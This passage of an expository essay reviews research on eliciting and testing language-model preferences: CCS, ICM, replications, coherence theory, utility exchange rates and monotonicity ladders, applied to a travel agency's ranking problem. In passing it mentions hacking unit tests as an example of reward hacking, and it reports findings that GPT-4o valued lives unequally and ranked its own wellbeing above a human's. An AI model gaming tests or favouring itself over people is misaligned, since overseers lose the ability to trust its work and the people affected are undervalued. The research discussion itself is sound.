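The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25. The loss is zero if the probe gives "Yes" 1 and "No" 0, and also if it gives "Yes" 0 and "No" 1.

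The loss therefore doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored both readings against some known correct answers and kept the more accurate one. They also suggest using conjunctions, which would avoid the need for those answers. If the probe puts "cats are mammals" in one group and "cats are reptiles" in the other, the group that contains "cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" has to be the false one. This wouldn't help the agency much. The word "and" works the same way whether long holidays are better or worse than short ones, so conjunctions can identify the label for "true" without favouring either ranking.

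CCS was 71.2% accurate on average across ten sets of questions and five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model didn't fall.

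They had hoped that few features of a language model other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any feature can be. The probe can follow any rule that sorts questions into two groups, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. It gives "Yes" 1 and "No" 0 for every question in one group, and the reverse in the other. The loss is zero because each pair of probabilities adds up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

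A second theorem covers probes that are less than perfectly confident. Given any probe and any set of answers, we can replace the probe's p with 1 − p on every question where the two disagree. The new probe gives the chosen answers and has the same loss, provided we slightly correct the loss formula so that it treats "Yes" and "No" alike.

These theorems show that the unwanted probes exist, but training might never find them, and a probe like the one in CCS might be too simple to represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and looked for a probe that would separate positive reviews from negative ones. Its accuracy at this fell to 50%, and in many runs it perfectly separated the reviews ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". Simpler methods that look for the largest difference between activations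 failed in the same way.

Real data sets don't have the word "banana" inserted at random, but another of their experiments is closer to the agency's problem. The prompt described the general views of a character called Alice without stating her opinion of any particular text. On the texts where her views mattered, almost half of the probes learned to predict what Alice would say. A language model is trained on the opinions of many people and can imitate them, and each of those people could give the agency a consistent set of answers.

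### Adding predictability

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second criterion. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels with high mutual predictability, which is how well a language model can infer each label in a set from all the others. The score of a set of labels is

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) - I$$

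Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label, true or false. P is the probability a pretrained model gives that label after reading the other claims and their labels. A pretrained model has learned to predict text but hasn't been trained further to be a helpful assistant. I is the number of logical conflicts, and α, usually 50, sets the weight of predictability relative to conflicts.

The paper illustrates this with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. (Hacking unit tests means tricking the automatic checks on a program instead of fixing it.) There are 16 ways to label them. The first two statements must get opposite labels, and so must the last two, which leaves four ways. One of these favours honesty and correct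 code, one favours lying and hacking, and two are mixed. Suppose the model gives every label in a set the same probability, with these invented values:

| Labelling | Probability of each label | Conflicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are harmless | 0.9 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Lying and hacking are harmless | 0.7 | 0 | −71.3 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 0 | −138.6 |
| All four statements are true | 0.95 | 4 | −14.3 |

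Predictability rules out the mixed labellings, because somebody who approves of lying probably approves of hacking too. It also breaks the tie between the first row and the second, which logic alone couldn't do. But the first row scores higher only because the model learned from text in which most people associate harmlessness with honesty, which makes that row's labels more likely. If most of that text had praised lying, the second row could have scored higher.

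The last row is contradictory but gets the best score, because the model easily predicts another "true" after a long run of them. (The formula counts each conflicting pair twice, once in each order.) The penalty for conflicts can therefore be too small to prevent them. Wen and colleagues found many conflicts when they relied on the score alone, so their search also repairs conflicts as it goes.

The search starts with about eight claims labelled at random. At each step it picks a claim, which may already have a label, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled claims. It resolves any conflict by trying the consistent combinations and keeping the one with the best score. The search keeps any change that raises the overall score. It sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with its early guesses,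 but it does this less often as it goes on. With the paper's settings, it accepts a drop of 5 points about 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time at the thousandth.

### How good the labels were

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Alpaca, a set of user requests, each with two responses. The model had to judge which response was more helpful and harmless. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was 68.0% accurate when fine-tuned on labels from ICM, 65.5% when fine-tuned on human labels, and 65.2% when fine-tuned on labels from GPT-4o. CCS was 53.0% accurate.

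This is an impressive result for a method that uses no labels. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of four human judges, so people's values still determined which answers counted as correct. The human labels used for training came from one judge per pair, which made them noisier than the majority labels used for testing. The lead of 2.5 points is also fairly small for a test with 933 examples.

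In an ablation, the experimenters removed logical consistency from the method to see what it contributed. Without it, the search on Alpaca almost always ended in degenerate labels, such as the same label for every claim. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this rarely happened, and the results were only moderately worse. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to the method's performance. On Alpaca, though, the method would be useless without the rule that two responses can't both be better than each other. The rule prevents degenerate labels but doesn't influence which response is labeled better.

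In their most ambitious test, the researchers used ICM to label comparisons of responses according to which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained a reward model on those labels, then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet to score well with it. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. On average the two did equally well. The one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code.

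Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus and comparable to those Anthropic uses in production, graded both assistants. The experiment therefore measured how well each assistant met that model's existing standard for a good response. If the grader wrongly favours some kind of answer, an assistant that gives more answers of that kind will look better than it is. The assistants' equal average scores also depend on how much a better chat answer counts compared with a worse piece of code. Someone also had to choose the words "helpful, harmless, and honest". Human values therefore still influenced both the instructions and the grades of the assistant trained without human labels.

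Wen and colleagues also tested the reward models directly, with less favourable results. ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human labels, but with Claude 4 Sonnet it did worse on average than training on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult sets of comparisons, most of the reward models were close to guessing, whereas the one based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained on 5,000 human labels was 66% accurate. The human labels evidently contained information that the search didn't find in the pretrained model.

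### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one test to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and had a language model write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". That poem always counted as the better one. ICM had to label the pairs with only the instruction to judge which poem was better, and its labels were no more accurate than guessing.

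The preference for poems with the sun is coherent. It never ranks each of two poems above the other, and it is easy to predict once someone has noticed it. Preferences for poems without the sun, for rhyme, or for short lines are coherent too. The person's taste determines which preference is correct, and neither the poems nor the instructions contained any information about that taste.

The result is unsurprising because Wen and colleagues designed the task to be impossible, and one invented taste doesn't show how often real preferences are this hard to find. But the agency could have the same problem. Its customers might dislike the forgotten fortnight for a reason people seldom write about, such as liking to plan their next trip by remembering the last one. ICM could produce a coherent set of labels that ignores this reason, and the agency couldn't detect the omission from the score. Wen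 and colleagues detected the failure with the poems only because they knew the right answers.

The model can surely recognise a poem about the sun, and it could imitate somebody who loves such poems, so the failure also doesn't mean that it lacks the concept. But it had no reason to connect "better" with the sun in this task. A person could supply the connection in one sentence, but that sentence would be a new human judgement.

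### Attempts to repeat the results

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran the published ICM code with the original settings and couldn't reproduce the results on the two data sets they tried. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256. On a task of guessing the sex of a blog's author, accuracy reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would have given more accurate labels, but finding the peak requires correct answers. Other researchers told the team about similar problems.

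They also looked for simpler methods that work as well. One was to show the model a few examples with random labels before asking for its judgement. Across three tasks, this closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between the model's performance without examples and its performance with many correctly labelled ones. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its performance with correct labels. A random label carries no information about which response is better, so the example probably helps by showing the model what sort of question it has to answer, letting it draw on what it learned in pretraining.

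A slightly more elaborate method recovered between 83% and 100% of the gap. The model labels some examples, and Shrivastava and colleagues correct any contradictions, then give the model these labeled examples when it labels the next ones. This takes much less computation than ICM, which reconsiders all the existing labels every time it adds one.

But these methods fell behind when the number of examples grew from about 2,000 to about 30,000. Models fine-tuned on correct labels gained roughly ten percentage points, while the unsupervised methods gained less or nothing, and some dropped to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the model learns something new from a large set of correct labels, while the unsupervised methods only bring out what it has already learned. They didn't test ICM with this many examples.

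They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA test. ICM's consistency check there required two answers to the same question to have the same label whenever their *correct* labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. The check required the model to label all four true or all four false, so if it correctly labeled one false, it had to label the other three correctly too. ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is weaker evidence than it looks, because the apparently neutral consistency rule contained part of the answer key.

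### A theory of when it works

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why such methods can succeed. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set. That probability is the probability of the first answer, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. ICM's score is slightly different because the model predicts each label from all the others rather than from the earlier ones.

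In their example, a model assigns a 30% chance to a person putting mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Otherwise the person has mustard or another sauce on burgers, and ketchup or another sauce on fries, with a 17.5% chance for each of the four combinations. Taken separately, mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more likely (35%) than mayonnaise (30%). But the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise on both, since every other pair has only a 17.5% chance.

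If these percentages describe a population, 70% of people don't use mayonnaise on either food. The method picks the taste of a minority because the people in that minority agree with each other. The agency could get a similar result if 30% of travellers agreed on everything and the rest differed in small ways.

Qiu and colleagues then connect coherence with regularisation, the practice of penalising complicated explanations so that a learner doesn't merely memorise its data. The more coherent a set of answers is, the fewer bits a computer needs to describe it with the help of the pretrained model. Suppose the learner has N labelled examples and chooses the set of answers with the best balance between fitting them and being short. If the correct answers take L bits to describe, then with probability 1 − δ its accuracy over all the questions is at least

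$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2(2L + \log_2 e) + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

With 10,000 labelled examples and δ at 0.05, this guarantees 92.8% accuracy if the correct answers take 10 bits, but only 36.7% if they take 1,000. The guarantee disappears at about 2,500 bits. A model that can't predict which of two holidays is better needs one bit for each comparison, so 100,000 comparisons would take 100,000 bits.

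For the method to succeed, the pretrained model must therefore already assign high probability to the correct answers as a set. Qiu and colleagues also prove that a lower bound on worst-case accuracy is highest when the model used to measure coherence has probabilities as close as possible to those of the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process. They add that having the best lower bound doesn't make a method the best in typical cases, and they haven't compared theirs with other kinds of regularisation.

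Both theorems assume labelled examples, which ICM doesn't have. This matters for a case like the poems, where labelled examples can decide between the rule about the sun and its opposite. The rule about the sun may well be short, because a model could predict most of the labels after seeing a few dozen, but the opposite rule would be just as short. For labelling without examples, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the pretrained model has in effect absorbed labelled examples from its training text, so that maximising coherence alone can have the same result if the number of unlabelled questions is right. They support the conjecture with an informal argument and describe it as unproven.

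Maximising coherence for too long can also reduce accuracy. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 school maths problems, each time taking its other answers into account. Its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, but the best round of each run averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through. Although picking the best round afterwards exaggerates the peak, the runs typically ended well below it, much as ICM did in the failed replication. They recommend stopping when accuracy starts to fall, which again requires a way to measure accuracy.

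They respond to the worry that a conspiracy theory could also be coherent by saying that the pretrained model was trained on too many facts that contradict it. This is a reasonable answer for facts, although they leave open whether the training text is enough to single out one set of beliefs. The answer doesn't work for the forgotten fortnight, because no fact in the text could settle its value. "The process that generates the correct answers" also has no obvious meaning here until someone decides whose answers are correct: the agency's customers, travellers in general, or people who write about travel online.

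For values, Qiu and colleagues propose measuring coherence with a model already trained on human preferences. That seems sensible, but the values then come from that earlier training.

### Which values come out

These results are good evidence that the method can't supply values the pretrained model lacks. ICM failed to recover the preference for the sun, and random labels worked nearly as well as correct ones where the model already had suitable judgements. Larger sets of correct labels also helped in a way that the model's own labels didn't. The results are weaker evidence that the method retrieves values already in the model.

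A pretrained model doesn't contain just one set of values to find. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a data set has two prominent features. They took public statements that varied in both accuracy and political leaning, and asked Llama models which were factually correct. Almost every method they tried, including some that had learned from labels on an easier task, produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. They didn't test ICM, but they did test the procedure that takes less compute, in which a model reuses its own labels as examples.

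The prompt clearly stated the desired feature, but this wasn't enough. If the agency asks which holidays are better, the labels could likewise track which ones sound more expensive or get praised by travel writers. Such labels might be consistent and easy to predict from one another.

The same researchers mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what ought to be the case. They hoped the methods would give confident labels to the maths and uncertain ones to the politics. Instead, the scores for political claims varied almost as much as the scores for maths. Canavan and colleagues admit that the mix is artificial, but the result suggests that we shouldn't take a confident label as a sign that a question has a settled answer.

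"Retrieval" also understates what the model does. A pretrained model may never have read about a forgotten fortnight in Bangkok, but it can combine what people have written about pleasure, memory and wasted money into a ranking that nobody has written down. This extends the ranking to a new outcome, but it depends on the assumption that the associations most prominent in the training text are the right ones for these customers.

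Wen and colleagues suggest that people should still write the principles, let ICM label which responses follow them, and check that the model has understood the principles as intended. The agency could write "prefer the holiday that does the traveller more good". The model would then have to decide whether a fortnight she can't remember did her any good, and a person checking its labels would need an opinion about that too.

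## Testing whether a learned ranking can be trusted

Suppose the agency has a ranking that includes the forgotten fortnight, either from a reward model or from a language model that compares holidays directly. Coherence tests are attractive because the agency has few correct answers to check the ranking against, and these tests need none.

Tests for cycles are good at detecting random answers. Answers chosen by coin flip produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, so the chance that 20 separate triples contain no cycle is only about 0.3%.

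The agency learns much less from a pass. A model with every answer reversed would pass the same tests, so passing shows that the answers follow a stable ranking, but not that the ranking matches what customers want. A reward model that gives each holiday one score can't fail a test for cycles. The experiments below mostly concern language models that choose between options, whose choices can contradict each other.

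### Coherent choices with disputed content

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. The model saw two descriptions at a time and had to answer "A" or "B" to choose the state of the world it would prefer. The experimenters asked about each pair they used ten times in each order. Their default settings cover about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

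They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model in which each outcome's utility follows a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ²:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}$$

Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If A's mean is 1, B's mean is 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick A 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it should pick A 69% of the time.

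In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that these utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of the choices made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on pairs left out of the fitting, and 50.3% of those made by a program that answered at random. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with a model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test they used as a measure of scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle. GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the experimenters translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

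To see what the models valued, Mazeika and colleagues described amounts of various goods, such as N lives saved in a particular country, and fitted a curve to each:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

Suppose a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the second. Ten lives in the first country then have the same utility as one life in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The utilities calculated this way for GPT-4o were about equal for ten American lives and one Japanese life, and for ten Christian lives and one atheist's. GPT-4o's own wellbeing also ranked above that of a middle-class American.

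Most people will find these exchange rates objectionable because of their views about what lives are worth, which are value premises, and not because the rates are incoherent. A model that valued every life equally could pass the same tests with the same scores.

It is less clear what the rates measure. The prompt presented each option as an observation about the world, and an observation can imply more than its literal content. News that a hundred people in Japan have survived cholera is also evidence of a cholera outbreak in Japan. A model might prefer the same news from a country where cholera is common without valuing lives there more. This is the problem of individuation again, and the answers could be coherent whether they reflect how the model values lives or what it infers from the news.

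Close comparisons are also hard to interpret because some models kept answering "A", or kept answering "B", whichever option the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues average the two orders, which turns such answers into an even split. They argue that the models were expressing indifference, pointing out that averaging made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better. But averaging would also help if the models had a slight bias towards one letter, because such a bias would decide only close cases. A forced choice between "A" and "B" also leaves no way to answer that the options are incomparable, whether a model or a person is choosing.

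### Improving one thing at a time

Predicting left-out pairs is easier than it sounds, because each outcome in a left-out pair also appears in pairs used for fitting. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tried a harder test in *Incoherent Values?* by changing the outcomes themselves.

They took outcomes from the same collection and built a seven-step ladder around each one. The original stood in the middle, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. A ladder for the travel agency might run from a fortnight in a filthy hotel to a fortnight in a spotless one. They compared every step of 100 ladders with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each, so each model produced 3,000 curves of seven win rates. A curve passes their main test, strict monotonicity, if it never falls:

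$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7$$

Suppose a model, comparing two options at a time, picks a clean hotel over a shabby one, the shabby hotel over a weekend in Cardiff, and the weekend in Cardiff over the clean hotel. These choices contradict each other because they form a cycle.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed (range 10.1% to 80.1%). But when the models saw two steps of the same ladder side by side, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Similarly, people in scope tests find it easier to be consistent about two quantities when they can see both.

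The steps affected the models' choices. Ajayi and colleagues used 80% of the combinations to fit a formula that predicted each choice from the step's position and the identity of the outside statement, then tested it on the rest. For a random pair of trials, one in which the model chose the ladder's version and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time. When they shuffled the step numbers, this fell to 66.4%.

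They ran six of the models both with and without reasoning, meaning that the model writes out its thinking before it answers. These are the percentages of curves that passed:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

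Reasoning raised scores a lot within the GPT-5.4 family, but it made little difference to two of the other three models and lowered the third's score. Larger models didn't always score higher. Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 in both columns, and a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent. These results mean that a developer can't count on a larger model to pass every coherence test. Mazeika and colleagues did find a correlation with scale, but they measured something else in a different set of models, so these results don't refute it.

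### Is strict monotonicity too severe?

A curve fails if it falls even once, so the share of curves that pass can be much lower than the share of transitions without a fall. If the six transitions were independent and each had a 92% chance of not falling, about 61% of curves would pass. The average score of 59.5% is therefore compatible with the models getting more than nine out of ten transitions right.

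A coherent chooser could also fail the test because of random variation. Suppose one step's true win rate is 0.50 and the next step's is 0.55. With 20 trials each, the second step will win fewer trials than the first about 32% of the time. This objection is weaker here because Ajayi and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer every time, and the models' choices were mostly decisive.

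They answer the objection that the first measure is too strict with a second one, which finds the closest curve that never changes direction and checks how much of the variation in the win rates it explains. On average, it explained 93%. They conclude that the models respond to the steps in roughly the right way but don't keep them in order. That seems fair, but it suggests a less alarming picture than "incoherent values". If the agency only wants to tell a filthy hotel from a spotless one, small reversals between neighbouring steps may not matter.

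The test is too lenient in another respect, because a flat curve passes. A model that always chose the outside statement, whatever the hotel was like, would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but the smallest share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, at 58.0%. Reasoning lowered that share in all three GPT-5.4 models while raising their scores, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves. Flatness isn't always a fault, since a model should prefer a cure for cancer to even the best hotel room. Still, a strict score should be reported with the share of rising curves.

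The lowest score, 10.1%, is also hard to compare with the others. It comes from a version of GLM-4.5 without assistant training, and Ajayi and colleagues read its preferences from its probabilities instead of its answers. Exact probabilities rarely tie, so this model probably had fewer flat stretches to help it pass.

### Someone has to say which way is better

Building a ladder requires deciding which changes are improvements. Ajayi and colleagues started with 510 outcomes in 30 categories, by their count, and dropped eight categories, including jobs, books and sport, because they couldn't order the outcomes in them from worse to better. They later dropped individual outcomes, such as a 20% rise in the number of Hindus or Jews in the world, for the same reason. They also removed outcomes that varied only in quantity, and policies that either happen or don't.

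Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and human reviewers found 35 that needed revision. GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the steps and whether each step changed only the intended quality. On the second check, it clearly approved all six transitions in only 9 of the 146 ladders. Another 115 were inconclusive, and Ajayi and colleagues kept those unless they failed a different check. At least 91 of the final 100 ladders therefore came from the inconclusive group, so badly written steps may have caused some of the reversals.

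The score also depends on which direction the preferences run. Suppose a customer would rather forget her holidays, and the agency tests her on a ladder that runs from remembering nothing to remembering everything. Her win rates might fall smoothly from the first step to the last, and she could score zero even though her preferences are perfectly coherent.

Ajayi and colleagues have a good answer to this for the models they tested. When the models compared the steps directly, they agreed with the order, so most of the falls contradict the models' own choices. But that answer works because the screening removed cases where the direction is disputed. Even if everyone agreed that remembering more is better, a ladder would show only that the forgotten fortnight belongs below the remembered one, not whether it belongs above a weekend in Cardiff.

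The screening also left only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues report that models were least coherent on these two topics, and suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. There are too few ladders to support an explanation.

### Tests of the expected-utility conditions

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of language models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and scored them by the share of decisions that satisfied the conditions. Models that reasoned before answering scored consistently higher than models that didn't.

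They then examined the choices of one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, which followed the average payout almost exactly. A chooser like that would turn down a certain $5 for a 10% chance of $100, because the gamble pays $10 on average. When the prompt told the model to act as if it were afraid, it almost stopped gambling, even when the gamble was worth far more on average. Yet emotional prompts lowered its coherence score on the four conditions only modestly, so that score alone would not have revealed the large change in the model's attitude to risk.

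Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments by answering with a single letter, without any reasoning. They described each investment by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, and the models reliably preferred an investment with a higher return and a lower risk. But moving an investment to a different place in the list could change how strongly a model favoured it, and adding a third investment that was plainly worse than the other two could change the strength of the preference between those two.

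These shifts changed which investment came first only when two were nearly tied, which may reassure an investor. They still matter for preference learning, because reward models learn from the strength of preferences as well as their direction. If a language model supplies the labels, the other options on the list could change the scores.

All twelve models avoided risk, but to different degrees, so the same list of investments leads to different portfolios depending on which model chooses. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to have specific levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched those levels. A developer can evidently train a model to prefer either caution or risk. The choice between them has to depend on the customer's own attitude to risk, which isn't in the list of investments.

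### Consistent goals that nobody chose

Coherent preferences can also appear in systems that have never learned from a comparison. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second round of training with a different object. The maze never contained two objects during training, so the agents had no reason to learn which of two objects to prefer.

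Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. They used 24 objects, which made 276 pairs, and some had a colour or shape that had never been a goal. Each agent went through 100 mazes per pair. To test for coherence, they fitted one score per object to three quarters of the pairs, using the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model, and used the scores to predict the rest. For 108 agents, the scores correctly predicted which object was reached first more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

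Brown and Young rightly call this a non-trivial finding, since the agents' training didn't require it. But the scores reflected habits that no designer had asked for. Agents generally cared more about shape than colour, and after a second round of training they still valued features of their first goal. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. A reward for finding a red cross doesn't determine whether an agent should prefer a blue cross or a red ring, and an agent that consistently chose either would pass a coherence test.

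The test also used new pairs of familiar objects. Each object appears in 23 pairs, so about 17 of them were available for fitting its score. To imitate the agency's problem, the test would have to exclude every pair that includes a green object from fitting. That would remove 123 of the 276 pairs, and the other 153 would contain no information about the scores of the six green objects.

### A test protocol for the agency

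The agency should therefore hold out two kinds of data before it trains anything. The first is a random share of its comparisons, which tests whether the model can predict new pairs of familiar holidays. The second is every comparison that involves a particular feature, such as a swimming pool. The agency trains a model on the remaining data, tests it on the pool comparisons, and repeats this with cruises, guided tours and other features.

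Suppose the model predicts 78% of the random pairs correctly but only 61% of the pairs with a held-out feature. The 61% is a better guide to how it will do on the forgotten fortnight, but it's probably still optimistic. Even if the agency withholds all its customers' opinions of swimming pools, a reward model built on a language model was trained on a lot of text about pools, and much less about pills that erase holidays. Using its performance on pools to predict its performance on forgetting requires an assumption about extrapolation that more pool data can't confirm.

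Next, the agency should vary the descriptions. It has to decide in advance which changes shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, the language or the phrasing, and have a person check that each version keeps its meaning. If the fortnight's score ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 over ten versions and Cardiff's from 0.5 to 0.7, the model has no settled order for them. The agency also needs versions that differ in something that may matter, especially whether they mention the pill. If mentioning the pill never changes the score, the model may be ignoring it, and a test that used only paraphrases would give it a higher score for doing so.

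The third step is to check coherence, and the right test depends on the system. If a language model compares holidays directly, the agency can look for cycles, use ladders with many outside comparisons, add a clearly worse third option and ask about lotteries. It can also use Andrews's penalties as measurements without training on them. If a reward model gives each holiday a fixed score, most of this is unnecessary. A better score always means a higher predicted win rate against any outside holiday, so all 30 curves for a ladder rise or fall together. The agency needs to check only seven scores. If they are out of order, the model's ranking differs from that of whoever built the ladder, so the ladder tests the content of the model's preferences rather than their coherence.

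The last step is to check the ranking's content against the judgements of customers whose answers didn't train the model and who haven't seen its ranking. They should judge familiar holidays, combinations of features and the forgotten fortnight, and be allowed to answer "cannot compare". They should also judge the trade-offs that the ranking implies. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model's answer to a direct question may contradict the preference that its choices reveal. If the scores imply that a forgotten month is worth as much as a remembered weekend, the agency should ask customers about that trade.

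These judges need to be people. Mazeika and colleagues trained a Llama model to match the choices of a simulated "citizen assembly", in which a larger Llama model played six citizens per question, using profiles from census records. The trained model's agreement with the assembly on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This result shows that training can change a model's preferences, but it can't show that they now match those of real citizens.

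The sample has to be large enough to measure agreement precisely. If the model agrees with 70% of 100 independent judgements, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points, and with 400 judgements it is about four and a half. The agency should also compare the model's score with the best possible score. If customers split 70 to 30 on every pair, no ranking can match more than 70% of individual answers.

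### What the results mean together

The tests can disagree with each other, and the disagreements show where the problem lies. The table assumes that the agency has run them all and that the samples are large enough:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Coherent, and matches fresh judgements | The ranking is usable for holidays like those tested |
| Coherent, but conflicts with fresh judgements | The model consistently ranks by something other than what these customers want |
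| Incoherent, but mostly matches fresh judgements | The model is right on average, but single answers depend on the wording or the alternatives |
| Incoherent, and conflicts with fresh judgements | The agency shouldn't use the ranking |
| Predicts held-out pairs, but not held-out features | The model has learned the value of familiar features and can't be relied on for new ones |
| Predicts held-out features, but fails on forgetting | Forgetting differs from the features that the agency used as substitutes |

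The second result is the most dangerous, because the model looks reliable until somebody asks the customers. More consistency training wouldn't help, since the answers are already consistent. The agency needs different labels, or a description that includes whatever the model has missed.

The third result is easier to manage. The agency can average the model's answers over several wordings and orders, or it can use only the comparisons that come out the same way each time and have people judge the rest. A model that fails only between neighbouring steps of a ladder also falls under this result.

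The diagnosis has to start with failure under rewording, because it makes the other results hard to interpret. If the model agrees with customers when the brochure reads "two wonderful weeks" but disagrees when it reads "two weeks you will never remember", the agency can't tell whether the ranking's content is right until it decides which description is fair.

Fresh judgements may also fail to settle whether a ranking is right. Suppose half the judges put the forgotten fortnight above Cardiff, half put it below, and each half gives the same answer a month later. A model's prediction of an even split would be correct, but no single ranking would match both groups' judgements, however coherent the model is.

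## Revising judgements that conflict

New interviews can contradict old ones. Suppose a customer has told the agency that she prefers Amsterdam (A) to Bangkok (B), and Bangkok to the forgotten fortnight (N). In a later interview she says that she prefers N to Amsterdam. The three judgements form a cycle, so no coherent extension keeps them all. Dropping any one of them removes the cycle:

| Judgement dropped | Ranking that remains | Place of N |
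|---|---|---|
| N over A | A, B, N | Last |
| A over B | B, N, A | Middle |
| B over N | N, A, B | First |

The forgotten fortnight can end up anywhere in her ranking, depending on which judgement she drops. Dropping a judgement also commits her to its opposite, because the remaining two imply it. For example, if she withdraws "N over A" and keeps the others, transitivity requires her to prefer Amsterdam to N.

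Transitivity forbids only the combination of judgements, and all three repairs satisfy it equally well. A money pump gives her no reason to choose one repair over another, as with the job candidate's contracts. She could also split one of the outcomes in two, as Broome's Maurice does, but suppose she accepts the agency's descriptions and has to give up one of her judgements.

### Ranking the judgements themselves

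Logicians have a well-developed theory of the same problem for beliefs. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published conditions for revising a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it, now called the AGM approach after their initials. Haret and Wallner (2021) adapt this approach to rankings in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*.

Their procedure needs the old ranking, the new judgement, and an ordering of the old judgements by importance. It treats only the comparisons between neighbours in the ranking as old judgements, on the assumption that people stated these and the rest follow by transitivity. It accepts the new judgement unconditionally and keeps every old judgement that isn't part of a cycle with it. Then it goes through the remaining old judgements from most to least important, keeping each one that doesn't complete a cycle. If several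 are equally important and it can't keep them all, it drops them all.

In the example, the old ranking is A, B, N and the new judgement is N over A. If A over B is the more important of the old judgements, the new ranking is N, A, B. If B over N is more important, the new ranking is B, N, A. If they are equally important, the customer drops both, and then prefers N to Amsterdam but has no settled view of Bangkok.

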